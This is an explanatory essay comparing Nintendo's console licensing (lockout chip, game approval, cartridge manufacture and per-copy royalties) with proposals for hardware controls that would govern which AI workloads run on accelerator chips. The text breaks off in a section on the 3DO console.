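# Console licensing as a precedent for controlling which AI software runs on accelerator chips

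## What is console licensing, and what would the same thing on AI chips mean?

Under console licensing, the company that designs a video game console (the platform maker) decides which games may run on it and charges outside publishers a fee. Nintendo built the best-known version for the Nintendo Entertainment System, which it launched in the United States in 1985. Every console contained a lockout chip, running Nintendo's 10NES program, that stopped it from playing cartridges Nintendo had not authorised. Nintendo made every licensed cartridge itself, so a licensed publisher (a licensee) had to order its own games from Nintendo. The licensee also owed a royalty on each cartridge when it was made, whether or not it ever sold.

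The most capable AI models run on chips designed by a handful of companies, and several researchers have proposed chips that would slow down or stop without a signed permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip to block unauthorised use. Just as a console can block an unapproved game, a chip might block an unapproved AI model from running or being trained. How far the comparison holds depends on what these chips do, who owns them, and which part of Nintendo's position a chip company wants to copy.

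### The chips and the work they do

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Many of these chips descend from graphics processors, which is why people still call them GPUs. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors. It costs about $40,000, according to Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

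Chip vendors such as Nvidia and AMD design and sell AI chips but own no factories for them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced ones. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google buy the chips in large numbers, install them in data centres and rent them out by the hour. Google also designs its own AI chips. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of the computing power they use, so a developer whose model runs on an Nvidia chip may have no contract with Nvidia.

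AI chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. A training run produces or changes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The chips process a batch of data with the current weights, measure the error in the output, adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeat this a very large number of times. The final weights are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests and doesn't change the weights.

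Policymakers usually measure a training run by counting its arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 low-precision operations per second at its theoretical peak, so one chip would need 10^10 seconds, or more than 300 years, to reach the threshold. Ten thousand chips would need about twelve days, and longer in practice because chips seldom run near their peak. Adjusting a small model's weights, which a developer can do on a single chip in an afternoon, is also a training run. A rule that required approval for every training run would therefore apply to students and hobbyists as well as the largest laboratories, so nearly all proposals set a size threshold.

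### Firmware and signatures

Every modern chip relies on firmware, the low-level software that starts it up and then manages its memory, clock speed and links to other chips. Vendors use digital signatures to prevent anyone else from replacing this firmware.

Before releasing the update, the phone's maker runs the file through a function that computes a short fingerprint. The maker combines the fingerprint with a secret number, the signing key, to produce a signature, which it sends with the file. The phone holds a second number, the public key, which the maker stored in it at the factory. When the update arrives, the phone computes the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. If someone has changed even one character of the file, the fingerprint will be different and the phone won't install the update.

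The public key can only check signatures, so a thief who extracts it from the phone still cannot sign anything. If he gets the signing key, he can sign whatever he likes, and every phone that trusts the key will accept it.

None of this requires a connection to the maker. A commenter on *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a 2023 proposal on the web forum LessWrong, pointed out that an offline machine could still verify a chip licence if it were a small signed file containing the hardware's identity number and the licence's validity period.

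A signature shows only that the holder of the key signed this exact file. It does not show whether the file is any good, and it does not cover what the software does once it is running. A phone, for example, checks an app's code but not the photographs the app then opens. AI chips now work in much the same way. Nvidia's data-centre chips load only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and that firmware then carries out whatever calculations the customer's program calls for.

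### Four powers in one cartridge

Nintendo's system let it refuse software, limit quantity, charge fees, and judge content. These four powers are easy to mistake for one because Nintendo exercised them all through the cartridge.

The lock checked whether a cartridge contained the matching Nintendo chip and refused it if not. It could not evaluate the game, so Nintendo's staff reviewed each game before the company agreed to produce it. Because Nintendo put its chip only into cartridges of games it had approved, checking for the chip also checked for approval. Making the cartridges itself also let Nintendo limit quantity, since a licensee could sell no more copies than Nintendo agreed to make, and gave it a convenient time to collect its money.

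A chip vendor has no equivalent to a console maker's control over cartridge manufacturing, because AI model weights are files that cost almost nothing to copy. It would therefore need a separate mechanism for each power.

On an AI chip, the counterpart to refusing a game would be workload approval, under which the chip runs a job only if some authority has signed for it. A limit on quantity would apply to the number of operations the chip performs. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes one scheme in which the chip would use up its licence as it performed operations, then slow down or switch off when the licence ran out. The same metering would make it possible to charge per operation, the closest equivalent on a chip to Nintendo's royalty. At present, the vendor's main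 chance to charge is when it sells the chip.

Unlike the others, judging content requires knowledge that the chip does not have. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) suggest supplying some of it through flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), in which a secure processor sealed in with the AI chip can check and enforce agreed rules. Their examples include a cap on the total operations in a training run, a check that the developer has left out certain kinds of data, and a requirement to build a standard set of tests into any large run.

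To approve training runs, a vendor would need the power to refuse them and a way to measure a run's size across thousands of chips at once, since the rule would apply only above some size. The vendor would not have to judge content if approval meant only that a known company may carry out a run of a given size. If approval meant that the run is safe, someone would have to judge that, with less to examine than Nintendo's reviewers, who could play a finished game. Before a training run there is no model to test, only a plan covering the data, the intended size and the developer's precautions.

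If the authority approves deployed models, evaluators can test the weights because they already exist. The harder part is making the chip recognise those particular weights and detect any changes to them. The authority doesn't need to cap quantity unless it also wants to ration how much a model is used.

Neither kind of approval requires the power to charge fees, though that power may matter more than its absence from the list suggests. Royalties gave Nintendo a reason to run its licensing system. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes building safety checks into the software that Nvidia's customers use to program its chips. It raises the question of why a company growing on surging demand would restrict what its products can run, but doesn't firmly answer it.

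On AI chips, these powers could also be split between different parties. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes operating licences, which are signed, limited permissions that a chip needs to keep working, and allows for either the manufacturer or a regulator to issue them. A vendor could build the lock while a government agency decided what it allowed, whereas Nintendo controlled both.

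### Phones, consoles and other precedents

Writers on chip policy have mostly used phones as their example. In January 2024, CNAS supported its case with technology already in use: the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised apps; Google's data centres, where the company verifies remotely that nobody has compromised its chips; and multiplayer games that keep out cheats by using the Trusted Platform Module, a security component in the player's computer.

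These cases are precedents for different things. Apple comes closest to Nintendo because it refuses apps it has not signed, reviews the ones it admits to its store and takes a commission on many sales. That gives it three of the four powers, and it has no reason to want the fourth, control over quantity. In the anti-cheating case, a component in the player's machine produces an attestation, a signed report of what software the machine is running. The component doesn't block any software itself, and the game company decides whether to let the player into the match. Google is inspecting its own property, so its example shows little about controlling a chip that belongs to somebody else.

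In its December 2024 working paper, CNAS also cited a bad precedent, the Clipper chip. This was an encryption device from the US National Security Agency with a built-in back door that let officials read private data. CNAS argues that hardware controls can turn out like Apple's or like the Clipper chip depending on their design, and that rushing them out without research and testing could force a choice between security and usability.

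Chris Rohlf (2024), a security engineer, thinks the iPhone comparison makes the proposals look stronger than they are. He finds hardware controls on AI "conceptually very similar" to DRM, the digital locks that media companies put on films and music. He grants that the iPhone's security processor has largely held up, but defeating an export control would gain an attacker far more than breaking into an iPhone, so a determined state would put far more resources into the attempt. He adds that a software flaw common to every chip would make the attack easy to repeat, whereas a design with a separate key in each chip would force attackers to extract every key individually. And if some powerful chips lack the lock, buyers will get those instead.

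This is a strong objection to relying on locks in chips held by a hostile government. It is weaker for a data centre in a friendly country, where inspectors can visit and the owner could lose its business. CNAS itself accepted that commercial security features are not built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, and called for years of further work on them.

Consoles come up much less often. The clearest example is a 2026 LessWrong exchange about whether the world could restrain AI development without oppressive controls. One participant argued that a rule letting AI chips above about $1,000 run only signed code would hardly change anyone's life, since Android phones and iPhones already run only signed code and most gaming happens on consoles with the same restriction. Nick Tarleton replied that the proposal differs because no law requires the locks on phones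 and consoles, and people who dislike them can easily buy an unrestricted machine. He was willing to call the rule no more invasive than nuclear inspections if ordinary processors stayed open and only a few chipmakers had to comply.

Tarleton's second point is the important one. The lock on Nintendo consoles did little harm because people who wanted to run other software could use a home computer. If every AI chip carried a lock, a developer whose model was too large for ordinary processors would have no such alternative. But a lock that left an alternative open, as Nintendo's did, would fail as a safety measure for the reason Rohlf gave.

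Other writers use precedents outside consumer electronics. Tim Fist, a co-author of the January 2024 report, cited nuclear arms control in an interview on the think tank's site, CNAS (2024), arguing that seismometers made treaties limiting nuclear tests possible because they can detect underground explosions. Alexander compares chip rules with the American regime for controlled medicines such as Xanax, in which factories and pharmacies register with the government and submit to inspection. He was defending Plan A, a proposed US–Chinese agreement that includes chips either government could eventually halt. The medicines comparison supports tracking who holds the chips, but it does little to support halting them, because a pharmacy can't disable a pill it has sold.

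### Whether anyone approves workloads now

No public evidence suggests that any chip vendor requires customers to get their workloads approved today. Nvidia, the largest vendor, says in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". That statement doesn't rule out an approval system that customers know about and agree to, but Nvidia has announced none. According to CNAS, some firms sell chips with features they can turn off remotely, but this gives them control over part of the product, not over which workloads customers run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty proposed mechanisms for readiness and found that those that would enforce rules inside the hardware were among the least mature.

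Cloud companies see more of the work than vendors do. As Ansari notes, they already record which chips a customer used and for how many hours, for billing and for catching fraud. Researchers have trained classifiers that distinguish AI training from other computing jobs with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power draw and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. A cloud company can close a customer's account based on what it sees, but it usually does so after the fact, and the chip plays no part in the decision.

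US policy so far tracks the chips and their buyers. In January 2026, by Alexander's account, the US government began requiring chipmakers to vet their customers, and their customers' customers, as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. One rule also covers AI models, requiring the chipmaker to certify that its customer has promised not to disclose the weights of any AI trained on the chips without informing the US government. The chip cannot check whether the customer keeps this promise. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make companies verify where their advanced chips are. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, stresses that the bill's text rules out kill switches.

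## How did Nintendo decide which games its console would run?

Nintendo designed its licensing rules after watching what happened to Atari. At the start of the 1980s Atari dominated the American market with the Video Computer System (VCS), a console that played games from cartridges. *PONG*, a chapter of the economics book *Invisible Engines*, puts Atari's market share at 80 percent in 1980. Atari sold the console for $199, barely more than it cost to make, and earned its profit on the games, which sold for $30 and cost less than $10 to make. This business model worked only while people bought Atari's own games.

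### Atari and the crash of 1983

In 1979 four game designers left Atari and, with a music executive, founded Activision, the first independent company to make games for another company's console. Mailland, in *How Nintendo Bled Atari Games to Death*, attributes their departure to pay, since Atari's owner, Warner, paid royalties to its rock stars but a flat salary to its game designers. *The Game That Never Ends* (2025), a review of Mailland's book of the same name, also points to California employment law, under which courts generally refuse to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor.

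Atari had no technical means of stopping Activision, because the VCS ran any program on a cartridge and Activision's designers already knew how the machine worked. Atari sued, alleging theft of trade secrets and infringement of copyrights, trademarks and patents. The suit did not stop Activision, and other publishers began making VCS games too. They needed no permission and paid Atari nothing, though Atari was relying on cartridge sales to make up for the console's low price.

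The video game market collapsed in 1983. By one count in *PONG*, only five or six of the more than 130 significant game software companies of 1982 survived. Atari's sales fell from 5.1 million units to 3 million, and it lost $356 million. Warner sold it at a loss the following year.

People still disagree about why the console market crashed. *PONG* reports two explanations, that bad games had flooded the market and that a fad had run its course, without choosing between them. Mailland argues that there were too many publishers for a small market, so most couldn't sell enough copies to recover their costs. Quality fell, and some publishers turned to pornographic games, which caused a public outcry. Home computers were also getting cheaper, and the Commodore 64, released in 1982 at $600, drew attention away from consoles. Nintendo's president, Hiroshi Yamauchi, said in 1986 that Atari had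 given outside developers too much freedom and rubbish games had swamped the market.

The right remedy depends on why buyers left. If they had tired of video games, no control over publishers would have helped. If there were too many games, limiting the number would have been enough, without inspection. If bad games drove buyers away, inspection makes sense. The first explanation is the least plausible, since by 1989 Nintendo games were selling at a rate of 50 million cartridges a year. The other two are much harder to separate, because Nintendo limited the number of games and inspected them at the same time.

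Japan does not fit Yamauchi's view well. Nintendo had released essentially the same console there in July 1983 as the Family Computer, or Famicom, with no lockout chip. NESdev Wiki's *Cartridge and mappers' history*, a chronology by hobbyists who study the machine, lists only Nintendo's own games in the first year. Hudson joined in July 1984 with cartridges that Nintendo manufactured. That November, Namco began selling cartridges it had made entirely by itself, and Bandai, Konami, Taito and others did the same. Unlicensed cartridges also spread through Asia. Yet the Famicom thrived, and licensed games were still coming out in 1994. Nintendo already collected licence fees in Japan, which gave it some hold over the established publishers, but an open cartridge slot was clearly not enough to make a console fail.

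For the American version, the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), Nintendo added a lock.

### How the lock worked

Nintendo put one chip in the console and a matching chip in every authorised cartridge, both running the 10NES program. In the appeals court opinion *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc*, Judge Rader (1992) called the console's chip the master, or lock, and the cartridge's chip the slave, or key. When a player inserted a cartridge, the console ran the game only if it detected a coded message from the key.

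Nintendo's patent, *System for determining authenticity of an external memory*, explains the exchange in more detail. The two chips have the same design, and one pin, wired differently in the console and the cartridge, sets each chip's role. The version the patent describes most fully works as follows.

1. When the player turns on the power, the lock chip holds the console's main processor and its picture processor in reset, the state a computer is in while someone presses its restart button. No game can run.
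2. The lock chip starts the key chip at a fixed point in the clock cycle. Both chips take their timing from the same clock, so they run the same program in step from then on.
3. Each chip generates some random numbers and sends them to the other. Each does a calculation on the numbers it receives, then sends back the result. The lock chip compares this result with its own. It also matters that the answer arrives at the right moment.
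4. If the results agree, the lock chip releases the two processors and the game starts.
5. The chips keep exchanging answers while the game runs. In each round they use random numbers to pick one of several stored formulas, work out the answer and compare. A single mismatch is enough for the lock chip to stop the console.

According to NESdev Wiki's *CIC lockout chip*, when the check failed in Nintendo's console, the lock reset the processors once a second, so the player saw a blinking screen instead of a game.

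The numbers were random only in a limited sense, because both chips had to produce the same ones and anyone who had the program could predict them. Nintendo therefore had to keep the program secret, whereas a phone maker that uses signatures only has to keep its signing key secret.

The exchange did not involve the game, which was stored in separate memory chips that the lock never read. The patent describes the invention as a way of telling whether software is authentic, but the lock only established that the cartridge contained a chip that gave the right responses. It would reject a perfect copy of an approved game if that chip was missing, yet run any program that came with one, even if the program was unfinished, obscene or copied from a competitor. Unlike a phone's signature check, the lock could not detect that a game had been altered or replaced.

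Nintendo therefore controlled which games ran by controlling the key chips. Mailland says that both Nintendo and its rival Sega manufactured their licensees' cartridges to keep the lock's code secret, and calls the arrangement inefficient but effective. Licensees also never had loose key chips to put into other games. Atari Games, one of the companies left after the original Atari was split up, eventually made a working substitute for the key, which led to the case before Judge Rader.

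### One game's path through the licence

Nintendo's staff decided which games to allow, and contracts gave them the right to do so. According to Mailland's account of the NES system, a publisher that had passed Nintendo's vetting delivered its code to the company. Nintendo then added the key, made the cartridges under the publisher's name and sold them to the publisher, which distributed them to shops. Rader's account of Atari Games' December 1987 licence matches this.

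A later Game Boy licence between Nintendo of America and a California publisher, Bay Area Multimedia, shows the steps in more detail. It is available as FindLaw's *License Agreement for Game Boy, Game Boy Color and Game Boy Pocket* (2015). The publisher's signature is dated 1999 and Nintendo's February 2000. The contract covers a different machine and came more than ten years after the NES licences, by which time American regulators had investigated Nintendo. *PONG* says that the first Game Boy licences, from 1989, were identical to those for the NES, but the 1999 text doesn't prove what an NES publisher signed in 1987.

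The publisher first developed the game using Nintendo's specifications and tools, which it had to keep confidential. If the game was for the colour model, the publisher had to submit a sample before the game was half finished and show that it made good use of colour. Once the game was complete, clause 5.3 required the publisher to send Nintendo a prototype, the written instructions and a script of all on-screen text.

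Nintendo then checked that the game was compatible with the Game Boy, ran without errors and had suitable content. For content, the publisher had to show that an independent ratings board had given the game a rating other than "adults only", and the game also had to meet Nintendo's own content guidelines. Clause 5.3 includes no test of how good the game was, so a dull game that met these requirements should have passed. The closest it comes is the requirement that a Game Boy Color game look "significantly more colorful" than one for the older model.

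Under clause 5.4, if Nintendo rejected a game, it had to explain why in writing and state what needed correcting, and the publisher could then resubmit. Nintendo promised not to withhold approval unreasonably. Its approval was not a warranty, so the publisher remained responsible for the game's quality. Clause 5.5 required a similar review of the box, manual and label, with a limit of fifteen business days.

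Clause 5.6 made Nintendo's parent company in Kyoto the manufacturer. The parent company chose the factories and suppliers and kept the moulds and tooling. According to *PONG*, Nintendo had agreed to let developers make their own cartridges after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, began looking into its business. If so, that freedom did not extend to this publisher, because under clause 5.7 Nintendo would make the cartridges once it had approved the game and received an order. The publisher could hire another company only for printing and final packing, and Nintendo had to approve that company. Clause 3.5 also barred the publisher from distributing games electronically, so it could not avoid Nintendo's manufacturing by selling the game as a file.

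The rules for orders were harsher than those for approval. Clauses 6.1 and 6.2 set a minimum number of copies for the first order and for each later one, though Nintendo kept the figures out of the public filing. The price covered manufacturing, printing, packaging and a royalty, and Nintendo could change it at any time without notice (clause 6.3). Clause 6.4 required the publisher to provide an irrevocable letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay, for the full price when it placed the order. Nintendo therefore carried almost no risk if the publisher went bankrupt or the game sold badly. Nintendo delivered the cartridges in Japan, and the publisher paid to ship them to America (clause 6.5).

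If materials ran short, including the chips needed to make cartridges, clause 12.2 let Nintendo divide them "among itself and its licensees". It set no formula for doing so. Nintendo published its own games, so in a shortage it would be deciding how much its competitors could sell. A licensee with an approved game and a paid order could still receive few cartridges, and Nintendo's promise not to act unreasonably covered approvals but not allocations.

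### Five games a year and two years' exclusivity

Rader records that Nintendo's NES licences of the 1980s also limited each licensee to five new games a year. A licensee could not put an NES game on any other home console for two years after first selling it.

Nintendo presented the five-game cap as quality control, since a publisher limited to five games would presumably release its best work. But the cap applied to each company separately, and Nintendo had more than 30 licensees by the end of 1988, so together they could have released over 150 new games a year. By comparison, the console had only a little over two dozen games a year after its American launch. To limit the total, Nintendo also had to limit the number of licensees, which *When Does a Platform Create Value by Limiting Choice?* notes it did.

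That paper compares Nintendo with two British betting exchanges, Flutter and Betfair. Flutter started with far more money and let customers create a bet on any event they liked, including next week's weather, but Betfair, which restricted the events, won the market. The comparison makes it plausible that customers can be better off with less choice. However, restriction helps a betting exchange in a way that may not apply to a console, because an exchange needs enough people on both sides of each bet, and a long list of events leaves fewer people betting on each one.

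*PONG* says that Nintendo later relaxed the cap for very successful publishers, such as Acclaim and Konami, by giving them licences for five more games a year. This is a reasonable way to reward quality if sales are a good measure of it, but it also made publishers depend on Nintendo's favour to grow.

The exclusivity rule applied to individual games, so a publisher could still write different ones for Sega. But Sega would have most wanted the publisher's best NES games. Nintendo defended the rule as a way to stop other console makers from benefiting from Nintendo's advertising of those games. *Applications Barriers to Entry and Exclusive Vertical Contracts in Platform Markets* (Prieger and Hu, 2007) reports that the legal scholar Lunney disputed this defence in 1990 and that the courts never ruled on it directly.

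Prieger and Hu also tested whether exclusive games help a console shut out its rivals, using data on the PlayStation 2, Xbox and GameCube from 2002 to 2004. They found that one more exclusive game added almost nothing to demand for a console. They think this is partly because the biggest publishers were strong enough to refuse exclusivity, so mostly smaller ones agreed to it. The finding shouldn't be applied to the 1980s, because Nintendo had 90 percent of the American console market in 1987 and a publisher that refused its terms gave up nearly all the customers. The five-game cap also made it harder for any publisher to become big enough to bargain. Nintendo eventually dropped the exclusivity clause under scrutiny from the FTC.

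### The chip shortage of 1988

Publishers complained most about supply. *High-Tech Crisis Forces Publishers to Make Tough Choices* (Los Angeles Times, May 1988) reported that a shortage of memory chips was affecting video games. Nintendo had stopped making 12 older games, including a popular version of Donkey Kong, partly to free chips for new games. It had also postponed the sequel to The Legend of Zelda from February to October. Peter Main, its marketing vice president, expected the year's supply of games to be 10 to 15 percent below demand.

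The shortage was real. Japanese manufacturers, which made most of the world's memory chips, had moved production towards the type used in computers, leaving less of the faster type, SRAM, that Nintendo needed. The computer type was even scarcer, and some prices rose from $2 a chip in early 1987 to as much as $12. Sun Microsystems raised its prices, Hewlett-Packard postponed a new computer, and Sega also delayed games. When people suspected Nintendo of staging the shortage, Main replied that it "was nobody's design", according to a later TweakTown article.

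Atari Games sued Nintendo for $100 million in December 1988. The Los Angeles Times reported both companies' positions in *Claims Japanese Rival Monopolizes Market*. Nintendo said that making every cartridge itself ensured that games met its quality standards and that supply did not exceed demand. Atari Games said the rule shut out competition because licensees had to buy from Nintendo in quantities that Nintendo set. Its senior vice president, Dennis Wood, said the company had got "only a small fraction of the games" it wanted into the market. Atari Games estimated its losses at $30 million to $35 million.

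Nintendo conceded part of the complaint in its defence, since one of its stated aims was to keep supply from outrunning demand. The two companies disagreed about how tightly Nintendo restricted supply and whether it did so fairly. Some retailers liked the result. In a Los Angeles Times report that year, the electronics buyer for Target, a large chain of stores, said games were no longer proliferating as they had four years earlier. He thought there were enough controls on manufacturing to avoid another collapse, and that the games had improved. A buyer for a chain store would naturally welcome a system that kept unsold cartridges off his shelves, but that doesn't show that publishers or players were better off.

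If supply overall was 10 to 15 percent short, a licensee that received a small fraction of what it wanted did much worse than average. Nintendo may have favoured its own games or other publishers, or Atari Games may have asked for far more than it could have sold, as companies often do when they expect a supplier to ration them. The type of chip also matters. Motherboard's *The Year That the Entire Computer Industry Ran Out of Memory* says that Nintendo used SRAM most notably in cartridges that saved a player's progress. It is not obvious why a shortage of chips for saved games should have held back Pac-Man, which Atari Games had licensed along with Gauntlet and RBI Baseball.

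Wood was speaking on the day his company sued. Atari Games had been a licensee for only a year, most of it during the shortage, so its experience is weak evidence of how Nintendo treated publishers when chips were plentiful. Figures for what each publisher ordered and received, including for Nintendo's own games, would show whether Nintendo divided the limited supply fairly.

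## Why charge a royalty on every cartridge made?

Nintendo charged a royalty on every cartridge made, which the licensee paid as part of the cartridge's price, whether or not the cartridge later sold. Royalties on licensed inventions usually depend on sales instead. For technology licensed from US national laboratories, for example, Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists a percentage of the licensee's sales as the most common form of continuing royalty.

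### What Nintendo gained by charging early

A company that takes a percentage of sales has to trust the licensee's figures or pay for an audit, and it gets its money after the licensee does. Nintendo avoided both problems by charging a royalty on each cartridge made. It made the cartridges, so it knew how many there were. Nintendo of America's *Confidential License Agreement for Nintendo 64 Video Game System*, a contract with the publisher Interplay from the second half of the 1990s, required Interplay to buy all its cartridges through Nintendo, so the count included every licensed copy.

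That contract has the same payment clause as the later Game Boy licence. The letter of credit was "payable at sight", which means the bank paid as soon as Nintendo presented the right documents.

Unsold stock stayed with the licensee. Under the Game Boy licence on FindLaw, a publisher had 160 days after the contract ended to sell its remaining cartridges. It then had ten days to destroy the rest and send Nintendo proof, certified by a company officer. The clause offers no refund of the royalty on destroyed cartridges. Nintendo also sold the cartridges "as is", and promised its best efforts to fix manufacturing defects only if they affected at least 5 percent of a shipment.

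A console maker could charge a royalty on every copy made without owning the factory. Acclaim Entertainment's *Form 10-K* (2001), a game publisher's annual report to the US securities regulator, describes the publisher's terms with several companies. Acclaim paid Nintendo a fixed amount per cartridge, which depended partly on the memory inside. It paid Sony a royalty plus the manufacturing cost when Sony made its discs. Microsoft let outside factories make Xbox discs, but it had to approve the factories and charged a royalty on each copy they made. Only Sega, which had just stopped making consoles, charged Acclaim on sales. Acclaim was converting Sega games to run on Nintendo and Sony machines, so Sega had no lock or approved factory through which to count the copies.

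### What it cost a publisher

Suppose a publisher orders 100,000 cartridges at a royalty of $7 each and sells 40,000. It owes $700,000 in royalties, or $17.50 for each cartridge sold. A $7 royalty on sales alone would come to $280,000, so the publisher owes an extra $420,000 for the 60,000 unsold cartridges.

Suppose also that each cartridge costs $10 to make and that shops pay the publisher $30 for it. The order then costs $1.7 million, and the publisher has to sell about 56,700 copies to recover that, before it recovers any of the cost of writing the game. If the royalty were charged on copies sold instead, it would need to sell only about 43,500.

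The timing also affects how many cartridges a publisher should order. If the royalty is due at manufacture, one more cartridge costs the publisher $17 and brings in $30 if it sells, so it is worth ordering only if its chance of selling is above 17/30, or 57 percent. If the royalty is due on sale, the same cartridge costs $10 in advance and brings in $23 after the royalty, so the threshold falls to 43 percent. Charging at manufacture therefore discouraged overproduction without requiring Nintendo's staff to judge how well any game would sell. Nintendo may not have chosen it for that reason, since early payment was attractive enough by itself, but the effect suited a company that blamed the 1983 crash on a glut.

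Publishers could also lose sales by ordering too few cartridges. Acclaim reported that most of a new game's sales came within 30 to 120 days of release, and the cartridges had to come from Japan, so a publisher could miss much of the demand for a hit while it waited for more. Nintendo's minimum order, however, might require small publishers to buy more copies than they thought they could sell.

Discs reduced publishers' risk. According to *PONG*, they were much cheaper to make than cartridges, and publishers could easily order more if a game sold well. Sony still collected its royalty when publishers placed their orders.

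### Twenty percent of what?

*PONG* describes Nintendo's charge to NES publishers as a 20 percent royalty "on sales", which seems to conflict with the contracts. Both could be right if the percentage describes the size of the royalty and the contracts describe when it was due. The same passage reports that Nintendo fixed the selling price of every game and knew how many copies each licensee was producing. The royalty on a $35 game, for example, would be $7 per cartridge, so Nintendo could calculate the total from the order. This reading is an inference, because both Nintendo contracts are later than the NES licences of the 1980s.

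Sony's terms for the PlayStation 2 show a royalty that depended on price but fell due at manufacture. In response to a freedom of information request, the SEC (2018), the US securities regulator, released a November 2002 contract between Sony and a small New Jersey publisher, Destination Software. The royalty depended on the price that shops paid for the game when it first came out:

| Price to shops | Royalty on each copy made |
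|---|---|
| Up to $10.00 | $1 |
| $10.01 to $16.00 | $3 |
| $16.01 to $24.00 | $5 |
| $24.01 to $42.00 | $7 |
| Above $42.00 | 10 percent of the price, plus $2.80 |

Sony charged $7 if the publisher could not prove its price. The publisher couldn't cancel an order, and it paid the royalty and the manufacturing cost together, in advance or by letter of credit, unless Sony chose to give it credit. Sony allowed no deduction for returned games, discounts or shops that failed to pay. If the publisher later cut the price, reorders still carried the original royalty, but if it raised the price, the royalty rose too. Demonstration discs cost the publisher $1 a copy, including those it could only give away.

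Linking the royalty to price brought back some of the checking that Nintendo had avoided. Company officers had to certify the price before the first order, and Sony kept a right to audit. But Sony needed to verify only the price, which the publisher had set before selling anything. Sony also gave rebates of up to 20 percent on the biggest sellers, as credit against future royalties.

*PONG* gives a royalty of $3 to $9 a disc for the PlayStation 2. An economist's paper from the same period gives $8 to $10 a game for all three leading consoles. Under the Destination contract, a $9 royalty would require shops to pay $62 for the game, so the higher figures don't fit that publisher. Other publishers may have signed different terms, and Sony could change its rates on sixty days' notice, though a publisher that objected could end the contract.

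### Selling the console at a loss

Royalties paid for cheap consoles. Nintendo sold the NES for $249 at an operating loss, according to *PONG*. Sony launched the PlayStation 2 at $299, when some estimates put its manufacturing cost above $400. The first Xbox also sold for $299, and Prieger and Hu cite an estimate that it cost Microsoft $375 to make, not counting development or marketing. At a $7 royalty per game, each buyer would have had to get about eleven games from outside publishers for Microsoft to recover the $76 difference. Sales of its own games would have closed the gap sooner, and manufacturing costs usually fall with time. By 2004 the PlayStation 2 had a positive gross margin, according to a Sony executive, but Sony executives still attributed 60 to 70 percent of the PlayStation business's profits to royalties and Sony's own games.

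*PONG* explains the strategy as a two-part price, in which the buyer pays a low price for the console and then a little extra with every game. People who buy many games are usually the people who value the console most, so the platform maker earns more from them without having to identify them. The low console price also protects households that cannot yet know whether good games will appear, because the platform maker takes the loss if they buy few games.

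Because Nintendo charged the royalty on every cartridge made, each publisher carried the risk that its own game would fail, while Nintendo carried the risk that its customers would lose interest in games generally. Nintendo could spread its risk over the whole catalogue, but a publisher could spread its risk over at most five games a year.

The number of programs someone runs on an ordinary computer is a poor guide to what they would pay for it, since an author who uses only a word processor may value the machine as much as someone who runs dozens of programs. Hours of use are a better measure for AI chips, and cloud companies already rent them out by the hour, though the income goes to the cloud company rather than the chip vendor. Chip vendors need that income less than Nintendo needed its royalties, because they make their profit on the hardware.

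### Which side should pay

A console is a two-sided platform, meaning it has to attract two groups who each want the other to be there. Publishers want a console with many owners, and buyers want one with many games. A shopping mall also has to attract both shops and shoppers, and it usually charges the shops.

Hagiu (2004), in *Two-Sided Platforms*, tried to explain why console makers take most of their profit from publishers while the makers of computer operating systems take nearly all of theirs from users. Microsoft did both, earning from users on Windows and from publishers on the Xbox. In the simplest version of the model, the value of *n* games to each console owner is proportional to *n* raised to the power β, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the taste for variety. The most profitable split is then:

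*R* = β(1 + *U*) / [(1 + *D*)(1 − β(1 + *U*))]

*R* is the platform's profit from publishers divided by its profit from users. *U* measures how strongly the number of users responds to a better deal, and *D* measures this for publishers. The formula applies when β(1 + *U*) is below 1.

In this example, *U* and *D* both equal 1. If β is 0.1, doubling the number of games makes the console only 7 percent more valuable to its owner. *R* is then 0.125, so the platform earns a ninth of its profit from publishers. If β is 0.4, doubling the games adds 32 percent, *R* is 2, and two-thirds of the profit comes from publishers. These values are illustrative, but the model generally implies that the more users want variety, the more the platform should charge the people who supply it. Game players want more variety than office users because they finish a game and want another, whereas an office can use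 the same spreadsheet program for years.

*R* also rises with *U*, because a low console price is worth more to the platform when it brings in many extra buyers. *R* falls as *D* rises, because the platform can't charge as much to publishers who would easily leave.

Under the simple formula, the platform still profits on the console. Hagiu derives below-cost pricing by supposing that buyers worry more than publishers that the games will never arrive. With β at 0.4 and *U* at 1, if publishers see no chance of that, the platform should sell the console below cost once buyers put the chance at a third or more. American buyers in 1985 had good reason to worry, because most game companies had gone out of business two years earlier.

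The model has limits as an account of Nintendo. It assumes that all games are equally good, and Hagiu ranked industries by their taste for variety from casual observation, not measurement. Wireless phone networks did not fit the pattern. In the main version, the platform charges publishers a fixed fee for access, so the model explains why publishers should pay but not why they should pay on every cartridge. The reasons to charge per cartridge are that the charge follows use and is easy to collect at the factory, as described above.

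### The console with the low royalty

3DO charged publishers about a fifth of the royalty its competitors did. Trip Hawkins, the founder of the publisher Electronic Arts, started the company in 1991. It designed a console but licensed the design to electronics companies such as Matsushita and Sanyo, which made and sold the machines.

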